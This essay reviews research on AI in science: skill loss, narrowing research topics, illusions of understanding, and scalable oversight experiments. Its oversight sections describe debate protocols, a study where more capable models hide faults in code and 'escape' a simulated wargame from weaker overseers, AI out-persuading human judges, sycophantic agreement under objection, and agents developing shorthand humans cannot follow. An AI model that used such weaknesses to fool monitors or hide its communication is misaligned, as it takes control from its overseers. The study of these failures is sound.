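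Professional Go players improved while training with superhuman programs, so practising with a machine that gives answers freely does not always weaken people's skills. But these players had already mastered the game, and they had to play their tournaments without the programs.

### Do scientists who use AI study a narrower range of topics?

AI may also influence which questions scientists choose, even when they don't ask it for advice. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (2026), analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers had used AI, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts. It identified 310,957 such papers, 0.75% of the total.

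Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. AI users who started in junior roles also led their first project 1.37 years sooner. But the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics.

To measure the range, Hao and colleagues used a program that turns each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for papers on similar subjects. The lists work like map coordinates, except that there are 768 of them instead of two. The researchers drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a discipline, calculated their average position *c*, and took the distance from there to the farthest paper:

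range = max ‖*p*ᵢ − *c*‖

Here *p*ᵢ is the position of paper *i*. They repeated this 1,000 times for AI papers and 1,000 times for other papers, using samples of the same size because a larger sample would tend to have a larger range. The AI papers had the smaller range in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. The distance to the farthest paper depends on a single outlier in each sample, but the AI papers were also less evenly spread over topics.

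The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, not a measure of how much science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers are so small a share of the total that they could hardly have narrowed it that much. They also share a method, and their abstracts share terms such as "neural network", which should place them closer together whatever their topics. Papers that all used electron microscopes might be just as tightly grouped. A comparison with papers that share some other method would show how much of the narrowing is specific to AI.

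The gains for individual scientists are even harder to interpret, because scientists choose whether to use AI, and those who do may have more money, data or ambition. Hao and colleagues' analysis of careers also counted anyone who had published an AI paper as an AI user, and prolific scientists have more chances to publish one. If 0.75% of papers use AI and these are spread at random, someone with 50 papers has a 31% chance of having at least one AI paper, and someone with five has a 4% chance. The advantage remained when the team compared scientists with similar early careers, which answers part of this objection, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

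Their explanation for the narrowing is still plausible. Of the possible causes they examined, the availability of data mattered most, while a topic's earlier impact and funding hardly mattered. Machine learning needs many examples, so researchers who use it choose topics with plenty of data. Work that followed up AI papers was also less connected. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were working separately on the same popular problem.

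AlphaFold seems to have had the opposite effect, moving biologists towards proteins they had neglected. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins whose structures were unknown before AlphaFold rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. They found no sign yet of a similar shift in early drug development.

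These findings are compatible, because a scientist who needs data to train a model is drawn to well-studied topics, while one who receives a good prediction for an obscure protein can start working on that protein. Neither study provides much evidence about general research partners, which can suggest questions as well as help to answer them. Most of the AI in Hao and colleagues' data is older machine learning. If thousands of scientists ask the same few models what to work on next, the narrowing could be much greater than 4.63%, but nobody has measured this.

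### Three illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett fear that scientists would not notice if AI weakened their understanding or narrowed their questions. Their paper, *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), describes three ways in which scientists who trust AI could believe that they understand more than they do.

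Someone under the illusion of explanatory depth thinks she can explain something when she can only predict it. For example, a scientist whose model predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy concludes that she knows how the phenomenon works, although the model may bear little relation to what produces the data.

The illusion of exploratory breadth is the mistake of thinking that the hypotheses AI can test are all the hypotheses worth testing. Messeri and Crockett see a precedent in social science. When researchers moved their studies online, they began to rely more on questionnaires and less on observing behaviour, because questionnaires are easy to put on a website. If researchers in a field do this for long enough, they may forget that the field once asked other questions.

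Scientists under the illusion of objectivity believe that an AI system has no point of view or can represent everyone's. Some researchers have proposed replacing human participants in studies with simulated ones. The simulated answers would reflect the system's training data and its developers' choices, but they might look like answers from a fair sample of humanity.

To show that someone has an illusion, a researcher must measure both what the person believes and what is true. The trials with programmers and students were designed to measure what people had learned, and Hao and colleagues measured what scientists published, so none of these results shows that people were mistaken about themselves. Among the illusions, the illusion of explanatory depth has the best support from other research. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people thought they understood a phenomenon better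 after hearing that scientists understood it, and others in which students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated their own knowledge. They say it is an open question whether expertise protects scientists from this illusion.

Hao and colleagues provide some evidence of the narrowing behind the illusion of exploratory breadth, but not of the illusion itself, because a geologist may know that she chose a question because the data were available. None of the studies described here tests the illusion of objectivity.

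Messeri and Crockett do not want scientists to give up AI. They consider the risk low when a researcher uses it for routine emails or code she could have written herself. But if Shen and Tamkin are right, the range of code a beginner could write herself will shrink as she follows this advice.

### Which lost skills matter?

Scientists have long given up skills to machines, usually with good reason. Few of them can still use a slide rule, and science is no worse for it. By this reasoning, the programmers' quiz and the Turkish test were unfair, because they measured how people perform without a tool they will have for the rest of their lives. Preserving an unnecessary skill takes time away from research, and losing a skill matters only if someone will need it.

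The principle seems right, but it assumes that a person with the machine does better than a person did before the machine arrived. In the Polish clinics, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% before they had it, though that difference could be chance. Across 20 randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points on average, which is a strong argument for using it. However, Budzyń and colleagues point out that such trials compare doctors with AI to doctors without it during the same period. If working with AI makes doctors less careful on the days they don't have it, part of the apparent benefit is a decline in the comparison group.

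A scientist would still need a skill that her AI partner has taken over if she had to detect its errors. A research partner differs most from a calculator in this respect, because a calculator is right so consistently that hardly anyone needs to check it. Some skills are more useful for checking than others. A mathematician can leave the steps of a long proof to Lean, but still has to read the formal statement herself. For a programmer, the equivalent skill is finding faults in code, where Shen and Tamkin's AI group fell furthest behind. An error also has to be visible before anyone can practise catching it. When a doctor and an AI system both miss an adenoma, the doctor and patient may not find out for years.

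She would also need the skill to train a successor. Established scientists learned their trade before AI could do it for them, and they will keep working for decades, so a field could look healthy long after it had stopped producing people who can work unaided. Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams. The difference may only reflect the kinds of project that use AI. But if AI is replacing juniors, fewer people will get the training that senior scientists had, and most of the harm will fall outside the teams that save money this way.

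Finally, she would need it to continue her work if she lost access to the system. How much this matters depends on how likely the loss is, whether another system could take over, and how long people would take to relearn the work. A laboratory that could relearn a technique from a textbook in two weeks can safely stop practising it. If relearning it would take years and the last people who know it are about to retire, someone should keep practising it. A field can pay a few specialists to maintain the skill for everyone else.

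Scientists would need to be able to choose good questions in all three situations, and it would be especially hard to tell whether they were losing this skill. A programmer who can't find a fault soon knows it, because the program still doesn't work. But a scientist who has let her AI partner choose her problems for ten years may have an excellent publication record and no way of knowing what she would have chosen herself.

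## Experiments in which a weaker judge checks a stronger system

A juror can decide between two barristers without being able to argue either case. If scientists could judge research the same way, they might keep the final say over work they can no longer do themselves. Researchers in scalable oversight have tested this idea mainly by having AI systems argue in front of people or weaker models.

### How debate is meant to work

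Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of an AI system receive the same question and argue for opposite answers. Each copy sees the other's arguments and tries to expose the mistakes in them. After a fixed number of rounds, a judge who knows less than either copy reads the exchange and picks an answer. Developers can also train the system by rewarding whichever copy won. Irving and his colleagues hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, which would make telling the truth the best way to win.

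A long sum shows why this might work. Suppose the copies disagree about the total of a million numbers, too many for the judge to add by hand. The judge asks each copy for the total of each half and checks that the two add up to the total it claimed. Since the copies disagree about the whole, they must disagree about at least one half, so the judge has them split that half in the same way. After 20 steps they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up.

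This works because the disagreement narrows to something the judge can check. Many scientific arguments can't be narrowed this way. A forecast may rest on hundreds of weak considerations. A long argument may contain a mistake that neither copy can find, and if both copies share a false assumption, neither will challenge it. The copies might also cooperate instead of competing.

The judge must also recognise a flaw when one copy points it out. A second expert presses the objections that Hardwig's layperson could not assess herself, which helps only if she can follow the replies.

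### Judges who had not read the story

Earlier experiments by Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of debate did not help people answer hard reading questions. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported the first strong result with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (LLMs are large language models, such as GPT-4). Their judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they were not allowed to read, choosing between one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The debaters, two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, had the full text.

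The debaters argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn, and could quote from the story. Software marked the quotations that matched the text, and the researchers told the judges to trust only those. For comparison, some judges heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time on average.

| What the judge had to go on | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
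|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the AI systems more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made AI judges more accurate in debates, because the added persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. The judges became less accurate when they heard from a single, more persuasive adviser. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the same problem, in which judges agree more often with a stronger adviser, including when it is wrong.

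The human judges could also tell fairly well when they might be wrong. When Khan and colleagues set aside verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, about two-thirds of the questions remained, and the judges had answered 94% of those correctly. A laboratory could accept the confident verdicts and spend its time on the rest.

The judges in this experiment lacked only information. Anyone who had read the story could have answered the questions, whereas a scientist with a far superior partner may have all the data and still not understand what they mean. The marked quotations were also essential because without them, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, a debater could have invented a different story in which its answer was correct.

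### Smaller gains in later tests

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate had less of an advantage over a single adviser in mathematics, coding and logic than it had with hidden stories. It also argues that the usual comparison can overstate debate's advantage by forcing the adviser to defend answers it would not have chosen. Letting the adviser pick its own answer would make the comparison fairer.

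Two later experiments with human judges still favoured debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after consulting a single adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found a larger gain with debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and again none with a single adviser. However, those judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time after the debate. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, but its own statistical test does not support this.

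Among the AI judges in the same study, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. A judge that is usually right before a debate has more correct answers that it could be persuaded to change.

Other work questions whether judges are reliable enough for debate to work. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) concludes that judges' biases weaken the method. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) finds mathematically that, in training by debate, a small amount of error in the judge's verdicts can do disproportionate damage to what the system learns. Even the best human judges in these experiments made more than a small amount of error.

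People generally seem to judge better after a debate than after hearing one adviser, but most scientists who use AI today hear only one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a model's answer has only one adviser, even if she can question it as much as she likes.

### How far ahead can the system be?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight suffers as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models oversee other models in four games and gave each model a skill rating, as chess organisations do for players. If the overseer has rating *O* and the system it oversees has rating *S*, the overseer's chance of winning is:

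P = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

With equal ratings the chance is 50%. If the overseer has a rating of 1,000 and the system 1,400, the exponent is 1 and the chance is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. A gap of 200 points gives about 24%.

Engels and colleagues distinguished a model's skill at a particular game from its general ability, which they took from a public website where people compare models' answers. They assumed that a model needs some minimum ability to play at all, and that its skill then rises linearly with ability and may eventually level off. In debate, more capable models were better judges but hardly better debaters. When one model deliberately hid a fault in a program and another tried to find it, greater ability helped the hider much more than the seeker.

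Engels and colleagues used these results to calculate the chance that a chain of overseers would succeed. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, until the chain reaches the system that people want to control. Adding links makes the gap in ability at each step smaller, but every link has to succeed. If each of five links has a 90% chance of success, the chain has a 59% chance. The table gives the estimated chance of success for the best chain when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. With that gap, people would prefer the stronger system's answer about 10 times out of 11.

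| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the true answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The estimates for debate are far higher than those for the other games, but a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. As the gap grows further, the estimates for debate level off near 50%, while those for the other games generally keep falling.

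These percentages are a poor guide to what would happen in a real laboratory. The games are simple, the models were only following instructions to deceive, and the calculation extends straight lines beyond the data. Engels and colleagues also assumed that debaters would really oppose each other. More usefully, they found that the prospects for oversight depend heavily on the task as well as on the capability gap, so success at judging one kind of work is weak evidence of success at judging another. The overseers were also AI models, which developers can replace with better ones every few months, while human judges do not improve that quickly.

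### When more explanation makes judgement worse

All these methods require the judge to read arguments by a system that may be better at persuading than she is at judging. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI systems are in nearly 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

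The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000. Compared with the control group, AI moved opinions by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3, the canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary people by 4.7. About eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, did not make the debaters significantly more persuasive. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by 7p.

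The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. People could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

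Scientific findings differ from opinions about policy, and a chemist reading about her own subject can test the claims against what she knows. Most of the effect had also disappeared when the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later. But a scientist who consults her AI partner every day gives its influence less time to fade, and a superior system can always produce more claims than she can check. Khan and colleagues limited each transcript to 900 words, which may have protected their judges more than it appears.

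*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to science by using questions about physics, probability and logic. In one experiment, 420 students either discussed five questions with an AI model or saw only which answer it recommended. The last question was always one that the student had already answered correctly, with about 95% confidence on average, and the AI always supported the wrong answer. Students changed their answer in 17% of cases after seeing only the recommendation and in 42% after a conversation.

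The AI's record mattered only if students learned the correct answer after each question. Among students who got this feedback and talked with the AI, 67% accepted its final wrong answer if it had been right on the previous four questions, compared with 21% if it had been wrong on all four. Without feedback, students accepted the wrong answer 38% of the time from an AI that had been right and 48% of the time from one that had been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Feedback therefore protected students from an AI with a bad record, but a good record led many to give up a correct belief they had held with great confidence.

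In two earlier experiments, Jones and colleagues found that on the first question, which the students had felt sure about, true arguments changed their answers 84% of the time and false ones 57%. On the questions the students had been least sure of, false arguments changed their answers as often as true ones. If scientists are similar, they will be worst at telling good arguments from bad ones where they most need a superior partner.

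### Visible reasoning and polite disagreement

Many AI systems show a step-by-step account of their reasoning, or a summary of one, before they answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that this encourages people to defer to the system. The steps look like those of a careful expert, so readers assume that the system understands the subject, although the steps may not reflect how it reached its answer. In one study they cite, some clinicians saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, explanations made laypeople more likely to follow AI advice uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

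Lack and colleagues present an argument rather than a new experiment, and they accept that visible reasoning does not always increase deference. Jones and colleagues' comparison gives the argument some indirect support, but a conversation differs from a bare answer in other ways besides the reasoning it contains.

Lack and colleagues would discourage people from asking models for reasons at all. This goes too far for science, because it would remove the public argument that Koskinen wants scientists to scrutinise. But it would be a mistake to assume that an argument is sound because it is fluent.

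A scientist could also challenge the system and see how it responds. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, tested this with 14 models and more than 32,000 simulated disagreements. The simulated user asked a question and then objected to the answer, for example by calling it completely false. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, but in 85% they also apologised, praised the user or otherwise expressed agreement. When a model explicitly apologised, it still kept its claim 59% of the time.

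Models were often right to keep their claims, since about 96% of the first answers to factual questions were correct. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in under 1% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. The researchers used the same standard objections whether or not the answer was right, so the objections gave the models no new evidence about the question. A scientist who gets an apology after a vague objection therefore can't infer that she was right, or even that the system has changed its answer. A specific objection, such as a measurement that the answer fails to explain, would at least give her a reply she could check.

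### Which scientific questions could a judge settle?

Debate looks most promising when the argument depends on a fact the judge can look up. In First Proof, for example, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a paper by Larry Guth for a theorem that the paper does not contain. A competing system could have challenged it to show where the theorem appeared, and a judge who could not have solved the problem could still have seen that it was missing. The same approach might expose a missing control group, a duplicated set of measurements or a program that does not perform the calculation described in the paper. Where a proof assistant or a quick experiment can settle the question, scientists should use that instead.

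Debate could also help when two explanations fit the existing data. Even if neither debater can prove its case, the judge can ask them to name an experiment for which they predict different results. The laboratory then runs the experiment, so the judge no longer has to decide which system argued better.

Other questions are much harder to cover. Hearing two systems argue about higher-rank automorphic forms would not have taught Alpöge enough to judge between them. Khan and colleagues note that a stronger model's answer may rest on something it cannot support with a quotation or a test, such as a pattern learned from millions of examples. In research, both debaters may also be wrong, in which case the judge would choose whichever wrong answer was better defended.

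A debate about which problem deserves the next ten years of work might raise considerations a scientist had missed, but neither a debate nor an experiment could settle the choice. If the question is whether an AI system is safe, two copies of that system debating it may share the fault the judge is trying to find. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) leaves "fuzzy" tasks, which have no automatic check, to future work, although it describes oversight as most valuable for them.

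A laboratory that wanted to rely on debate could mix in questions whose answers it already knew, without telling the judges which ones. It would learn how often its judges choose wrongly, and the judges would get the feedback the students needed. But the experiments with low-confidence questions suggest the judges would do worse on questions nobody has answered.

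## Imagined futures in which humans cannot follow the science

Debate can help a scientist only if she can follow the step that decides the argument. In "Catching Crumbs from the Table", a one-page story in *Nature*, Chiang (2000) imagined a world where human scientists can no longer follow the science. Its superior minds are "metahumans", people whose parents chose a gene therapy for them as embryos, but an AI system that outperformed everyone at everything would put scientists in much the same position.

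### Scientists who only interpret

Chiang wrote the story as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. Metahumans share their findings by "digital neural transfer", which ordinary brains cannot receive, and the journals print translations that puzzle even the most brilliant humans. People enjoy the benefits of metahuman science, but they can't fully grasp it or use the tools that new research requires. Some scientists have left the field, and the others have turned to hermeneutics, interpreting what metahumans have done.

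Some human scientists decipher the metahumans' translated papers, and experiments have recently confirmed one reading of decade-old publications on the genetics of tissue compatibility. Others take metahuman devices apart to learn the physics behind them. The most speculative work is observing metahuman laboratories from a distance, including a particle collider under the Gobi Desert. The observers detect the collider's neutrinos with a portable instrument that metahumans also built, but the observers don't know how it works. The mathematicians who condensed the Riemann proof did similar work to the decipherers, but with Claude's help.

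Critics in the story call all this a waste of time, like Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when they could get steel tools from Europeans. Herche and Kern (2025), in *Scientists and Their Discoveries*, give Chiang's fiction a postcolonial reading, and this comparison shows why such a reading fits. Chiang's editor replies that the comparison would be more apt if humans had to compete with metahumans, but the economy provides plenty for everyone and humans are in no danger of extinction. He adds that interpretation increases human knowledge just as original research did, and that humans may think of uses that metahumans overlook, such as a therapy that would let adults gradually raise their intelligence to the metahuman level. Finally, he points out that the people who invented the technology behind metahumans were no smarter than his readers.

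The editor is right that someone who works out how a device functions has learned something no ordinary human knew. His best argument is the example of the therapy, but it supports new research rather than interpretation, since nobody would find that therapy by deciphering old papers. People would have to choose the question themselves and then do the research or persuade metahumans to do it. His last point establishes that humans can create minds superior to their own, but that is no reason to think they can understand what those minds discover.

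### How research could become unreadable

Chiang's humans lost touch with science because they lacked the biological means to receive it. In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), the computational biologist Matthew Carter describes how people could lose touch with AI research even if every result were public. He treats this as a separate problem from the opacity of the systems themselves, since people could see inside an AI system and still not understand what it produces.

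The mildest difficulty is the number of papers. Carter mentions a short story by Steven Peck in which AI systems publish eight million papers a day. To keep up, a million people would each have to read one paper an hour, eight hours a day. Any single paper might still be readable, and an AI system could pick out the important ones, but its selection would then largely determine what people learned.

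Unfamiliar concepts are a more serious obstacle. Following the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, Carter argues that scientific revolutions replace the concepts scientists think with, as quantum mechanics did. People have had generations to get used to each change, but AI systems might make several in a few years. According to *Modern Machine Learning and Particle Physics* (2021), quantum field theory takes at least 20 years to learn, and its successor might take 100 or 1,000. Five people could each spend 20 years on a fifth of a 100-year subject, much as Hardwig's physicists divided their experiment. But if the subject made sense only as a whole, none of them would understand it.

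In that paper, a physicist writes that he is content to let the machine understand, since he can benefit from sound economic policy without understanding economics. The comparison is weaker than it looks because other people understand economics and can tell him when a policy is unsound.

The last step would come when AI systems write mainly for one another. In January 2026 users registered more than 2.5 million AI agents on Moltbook, a social network only for AI, and some agents stopped using English. Carter admits that this was much closer to "AI slop" than to science, but agents working together on research would have the same reason to develop a shorthand. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) raises the possibility of mathematics that AI agents can communicate to each other but not explain to humans. People might then have trouble recognizing that a discovery had been made.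 The paper suggests looking for indirect signs, such as a system's ability to describe the same data much more compactly than before.

People can use a discovery without fully understanding it. Doctors have prescribed the diabetes drug metformin for about 70 years without fully understanding how it works. They can do so because they know the dose, benefits and side effects. Carter gives this example himself, but he still takes some comfort in the thought that people cannot use a discovery unless they can interpret it. Evans and Duede observe in *After science* that human control over nature is beginning to outpace human understanding of it. If a discovery that humans cannot understand can still cure patients and earn money, the need for useful results will not by itself make AI companies keep their research understandable.

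### Could a superior researcher also be a superior teacher?

A system better than people at everything would also be better at teaching, and its designers could train it to explain itself, which nobody could do with Chiang's metahumans. Mario Krenn, who uses AI to design physics experiments, has seen how much this might achieve and where it might fail, and *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes both.

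In 2017 one of Krenn's programs led to a new way of entangling photons that took the physicists weeks to understand. His group then wrote a program called Theseus, which represents each experiment as a graph of points and lines and removes every part the experiment does not need. People can usually understand the result at once. In one case they saw why a design worked for the simplest quantum systems and extended it to more complicated ones themselves.

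Hundreds of physicists had spent 20 to 30 years improving gravitational-wave detectors. An AI system produced more than a dozen designs that are, at least in theory, more sensitive. Krenn and two colleagues studied the designs for half a year. They could calculate that the designs worked but could not understand why.

Krenn and Champion therefore propose a "Teacher AI" that would explain such results, draw diagrams, answer questions and set exercises. To check whether the lessons had worked, they would adapt a criterion from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. Before running the software, a physicist who understood one of the new detectors could say roughly what would happen if someone moved a mirror. The test is necessary because,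 as *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) notes, people can feel that they understand something when they do not. A very good teacher might make this problem worse by offering a simple, satisfying and wrong account, producing the illusion of explanatory depth that Messeri and Crockett describe.

Nobody has built a Teacher AI of this kind, and the best evidence that one could work is the small experiment in which elite grandmasters learned ideas from AlphaZero. Georgescu's *Science Needs Scientists* draws on de Regt to argue that a theory is intelligible only to people with the skill to use it. If so, a better teacher cannot fully make up for a student's lack of research practice.

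Theseus suggests the more modest approach of requiring results in a form people can read. Carter likewise wants systems that specialise in explaining discoveries instead of making them, and a "translation layer" between human and AI science. But a readable result may still teach very little. *Mathematics and AI* (2026) gives the example of the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a certain kind of polynomial map can always be reversed by another polynomial map. It remained open from 1884 until July 2026, when a counterexample a few lines long refuted it. Anyone can check the counterexample, yet mathematicians complain that it adds no understanding.

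Requiring legible results may also slow discovery. If one laboratory accepts only results its staff can follow and a rival accepts everything that passes a test, the rival will probably find more. Carter thinks some loss of legibility may be unavoidable if AI is to make real breakthroughs. *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (Pettersen, 2026) reports that the computer scientists Eric Horvitz and Robert West have warned in *Science* that people are running out of time to keep AI intelligible.

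### Discovery without human abilities

Krenn and Champion believe that artificial scientists will need something like the traits of good human scientists, including curiosity, surprise and interest, redefined so that a machine can have them. For example, programmers already make game-playing agents "curious" by rewarding them for actions whose consequences the agents cannot yet predict.

Duede and Friedman argue in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* that discovery requires much less. On their account, a discoverer exposes or closes a gap in existing knowledge, by whatever means. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a second-year doctoral student, noticed an odd, regular signal on the chart of a new radio telescope. Others had to tell her what it meant, but she discovered the pulsar. By contrast, the Chinese farmers who struck the Terracotta Army while digging a well did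 not make a scientific discovery, because they were not exposing or closing any gap in knowledge.

Duede and Friedman's main AI example is the problem of packing items that arrive one at a time into as few bins as possible. A language model wrote and revised short programs over roughly a million rounds, while another program scored them. The system found a new rule that packs bins tightly without leaving small, useless gaps. Although the system had no general understanding of mathematics, Duede and Friedman think it would be odd to say that the rule had no discoverer.

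Duede and Friedman are persuasive about the word "discovery", but Bell Burnell's case shows only that the discoverer need not be the one who understands the discovery, not that science can do without understanding. Her supervisor, Antony Hewish, and other astronomers could explain the signal, whereas in the futures that Chiang and Carter describe, no human could. Duede and Friedman acknowledge part of this problem. A scientist who can explain why her result matters helps others decide whether to spend time and money on it, and they say that institutions will need another way to guide those decisions if AI makes the discoveries.

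### Four roles for people

Suppose the chemist's AI partner becomes better than she is at everything, including choosing problems, and people stop doing original research. If scientific careers last 40 years and people enter and leave at a steady rate, about three-eighths of working scientists will still remember doing original research after 25 years, the interval in Chiang's story, and none will after 40. Her successors could still interpret the system's work, commission it, study it or check it.

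An interpreter earns her authority through experiments. If she has read a result correctly, she can predict something that other readings do not, as Chiang's decipherers did. She needs to know older science well and have a lot of patience. Later generations could keep learning this skill, because each deciphered result is a new problem whose answer experiments can confirm. However, the explanatory systems that Carter wants would do the same work faster and probably better. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems the residue of mathematics and human understanding its product. Anyone who agrees can find interpreting worthwhile even when a machine has already done it, but it is harder to see who would pay for it.

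Commissioners appear to keep the most authority, but a system that shortlists their options can make nearly all of the decision for them. Krenn and Champion expect humans to remain "strategic leaders" who set directions and allocate resources, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes the scientist as a principal who answers for her AI delegates. But a research council might ask its system for the best five of 10,000 possible programmes and then vote for one. The members would never see the other 9,995 and could not judge them if they did.

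The council is in a stronger position when it sets aims. It can decide that a cure for a painful disease matters more than a slightly longer life, or that some experiments are too dangerous to run. Its authority here does not depend on knowing more than the system, because the people it represents will live with the results. Each generation can learn to make such choices without doing any research. But the ability to judge which questions about nature are deepest would probably fade, because scientists seem to acquire it by choosing problems and living with the consequences. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, still counts recognising important questions among the strengths of human scientists, but *Agentic Economies* warns that research taste is hard to teach.

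A student of the AI system has almost no authority, since the system already knows everything she will learn. But this role is the easiest to pass on, and it could preserve more research skill than it seems to. A student can spend a year on a problem that the system solved long ago, without looking at the answer. She has to choose a method, make mistakes and recover from them, just as she would if nobody knew the solution.

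Whether people keep trying to follow the science may depend a lot on motivation. Krenn and Champion ask why people would try to understand the universe once they had gone from "active explorer to passive student". *Math after AI* (2026) points out that chess is thriving although computers play it far better than humans, and predicts that education will remain a central task for mathematicians. Curiosity will surely keep some people studying. But professional chess players have an audience that enjoys watching humans compete, and it is hard to imagine a similar audience for human chemists.

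Independent checkers would have a veto because they could establish that a theory's prediction had failed, even though they could not say why a theory is true. King observes that the physical world does not try to deceive an experimenter, so checkers can learn something reliable even about a system they do not trust. They need practical experience that books cannot provide. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that students gain it by reproducing known results, even where a model has already predicted the outcome accurately.

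This would work up to a point, but knowing the right answer in advance would not prepare her to decide whether a surprising reading is a discovery or a fault such as a loose cable. Her teachers would have to include some false claims without telling her which ones they were. She would also need instruments that people understand. Krenn's team could verify its detector designs with software independent of the program that found them. Chiang's observers had only a metahuman detector, so they could learn little from a strange reading about whether the collider or the detector was responsible.

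Of the four roles, checking seems most worth protecting, because without checkers a commissioner cannot tell whether she got what she asked for, and an interpreter or student cannot tell whether the translation is faithful. But checkers have to be students first, so a society that kept only the committees would soon have nobody qualified to advise them.

### When institutions no longer need scientists

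A government that wants a new weapon or drug currently needs scientists willing to work on it. Those scientists can refuse, argue, resign or spend some of their time on other work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that such dependence has kept economies, cultures and states roughly in line with what people want. People also steer these systems directly, by voting or choosing what to buy, but much of their influence comes from the systems' need for their labour. If AI replaces that labour, people could lose this influence even if no AI system is hostile or seeks power.

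Kulveit and colleagues mention research only in passing, as a field where a similar argument might apply. That argument could start with a funding agency whose panels of scientists take six months to assess proposals. An AI system does it in a day and chooses better, so the agency asks the panels only to approve the system's choices. Over ten years the panels overrule it a few times, usually with worse results, and the agency stops convening them. Students notice that the system makes the decisions and does the research, and fewer of them begin a doctorate. Universities close laboratories that have no students. After 40 years the agency's charter may still give humans the final say, but nobody is left who could use it well.

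Everyone in this story makes a sensible decision at each step. An agency that kept its panels would fall behind one that did not, and Kulveit and colleagues expect such competition to be the main cause of this process. They call what the students do "anticipatory disinvestment", which means people stop developing an ability because they expect a machine to have it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar sequence in government. Institutions treat human deliberation as a harmful delay and hand more decisions to AI, until people can no longer contest those decisions.

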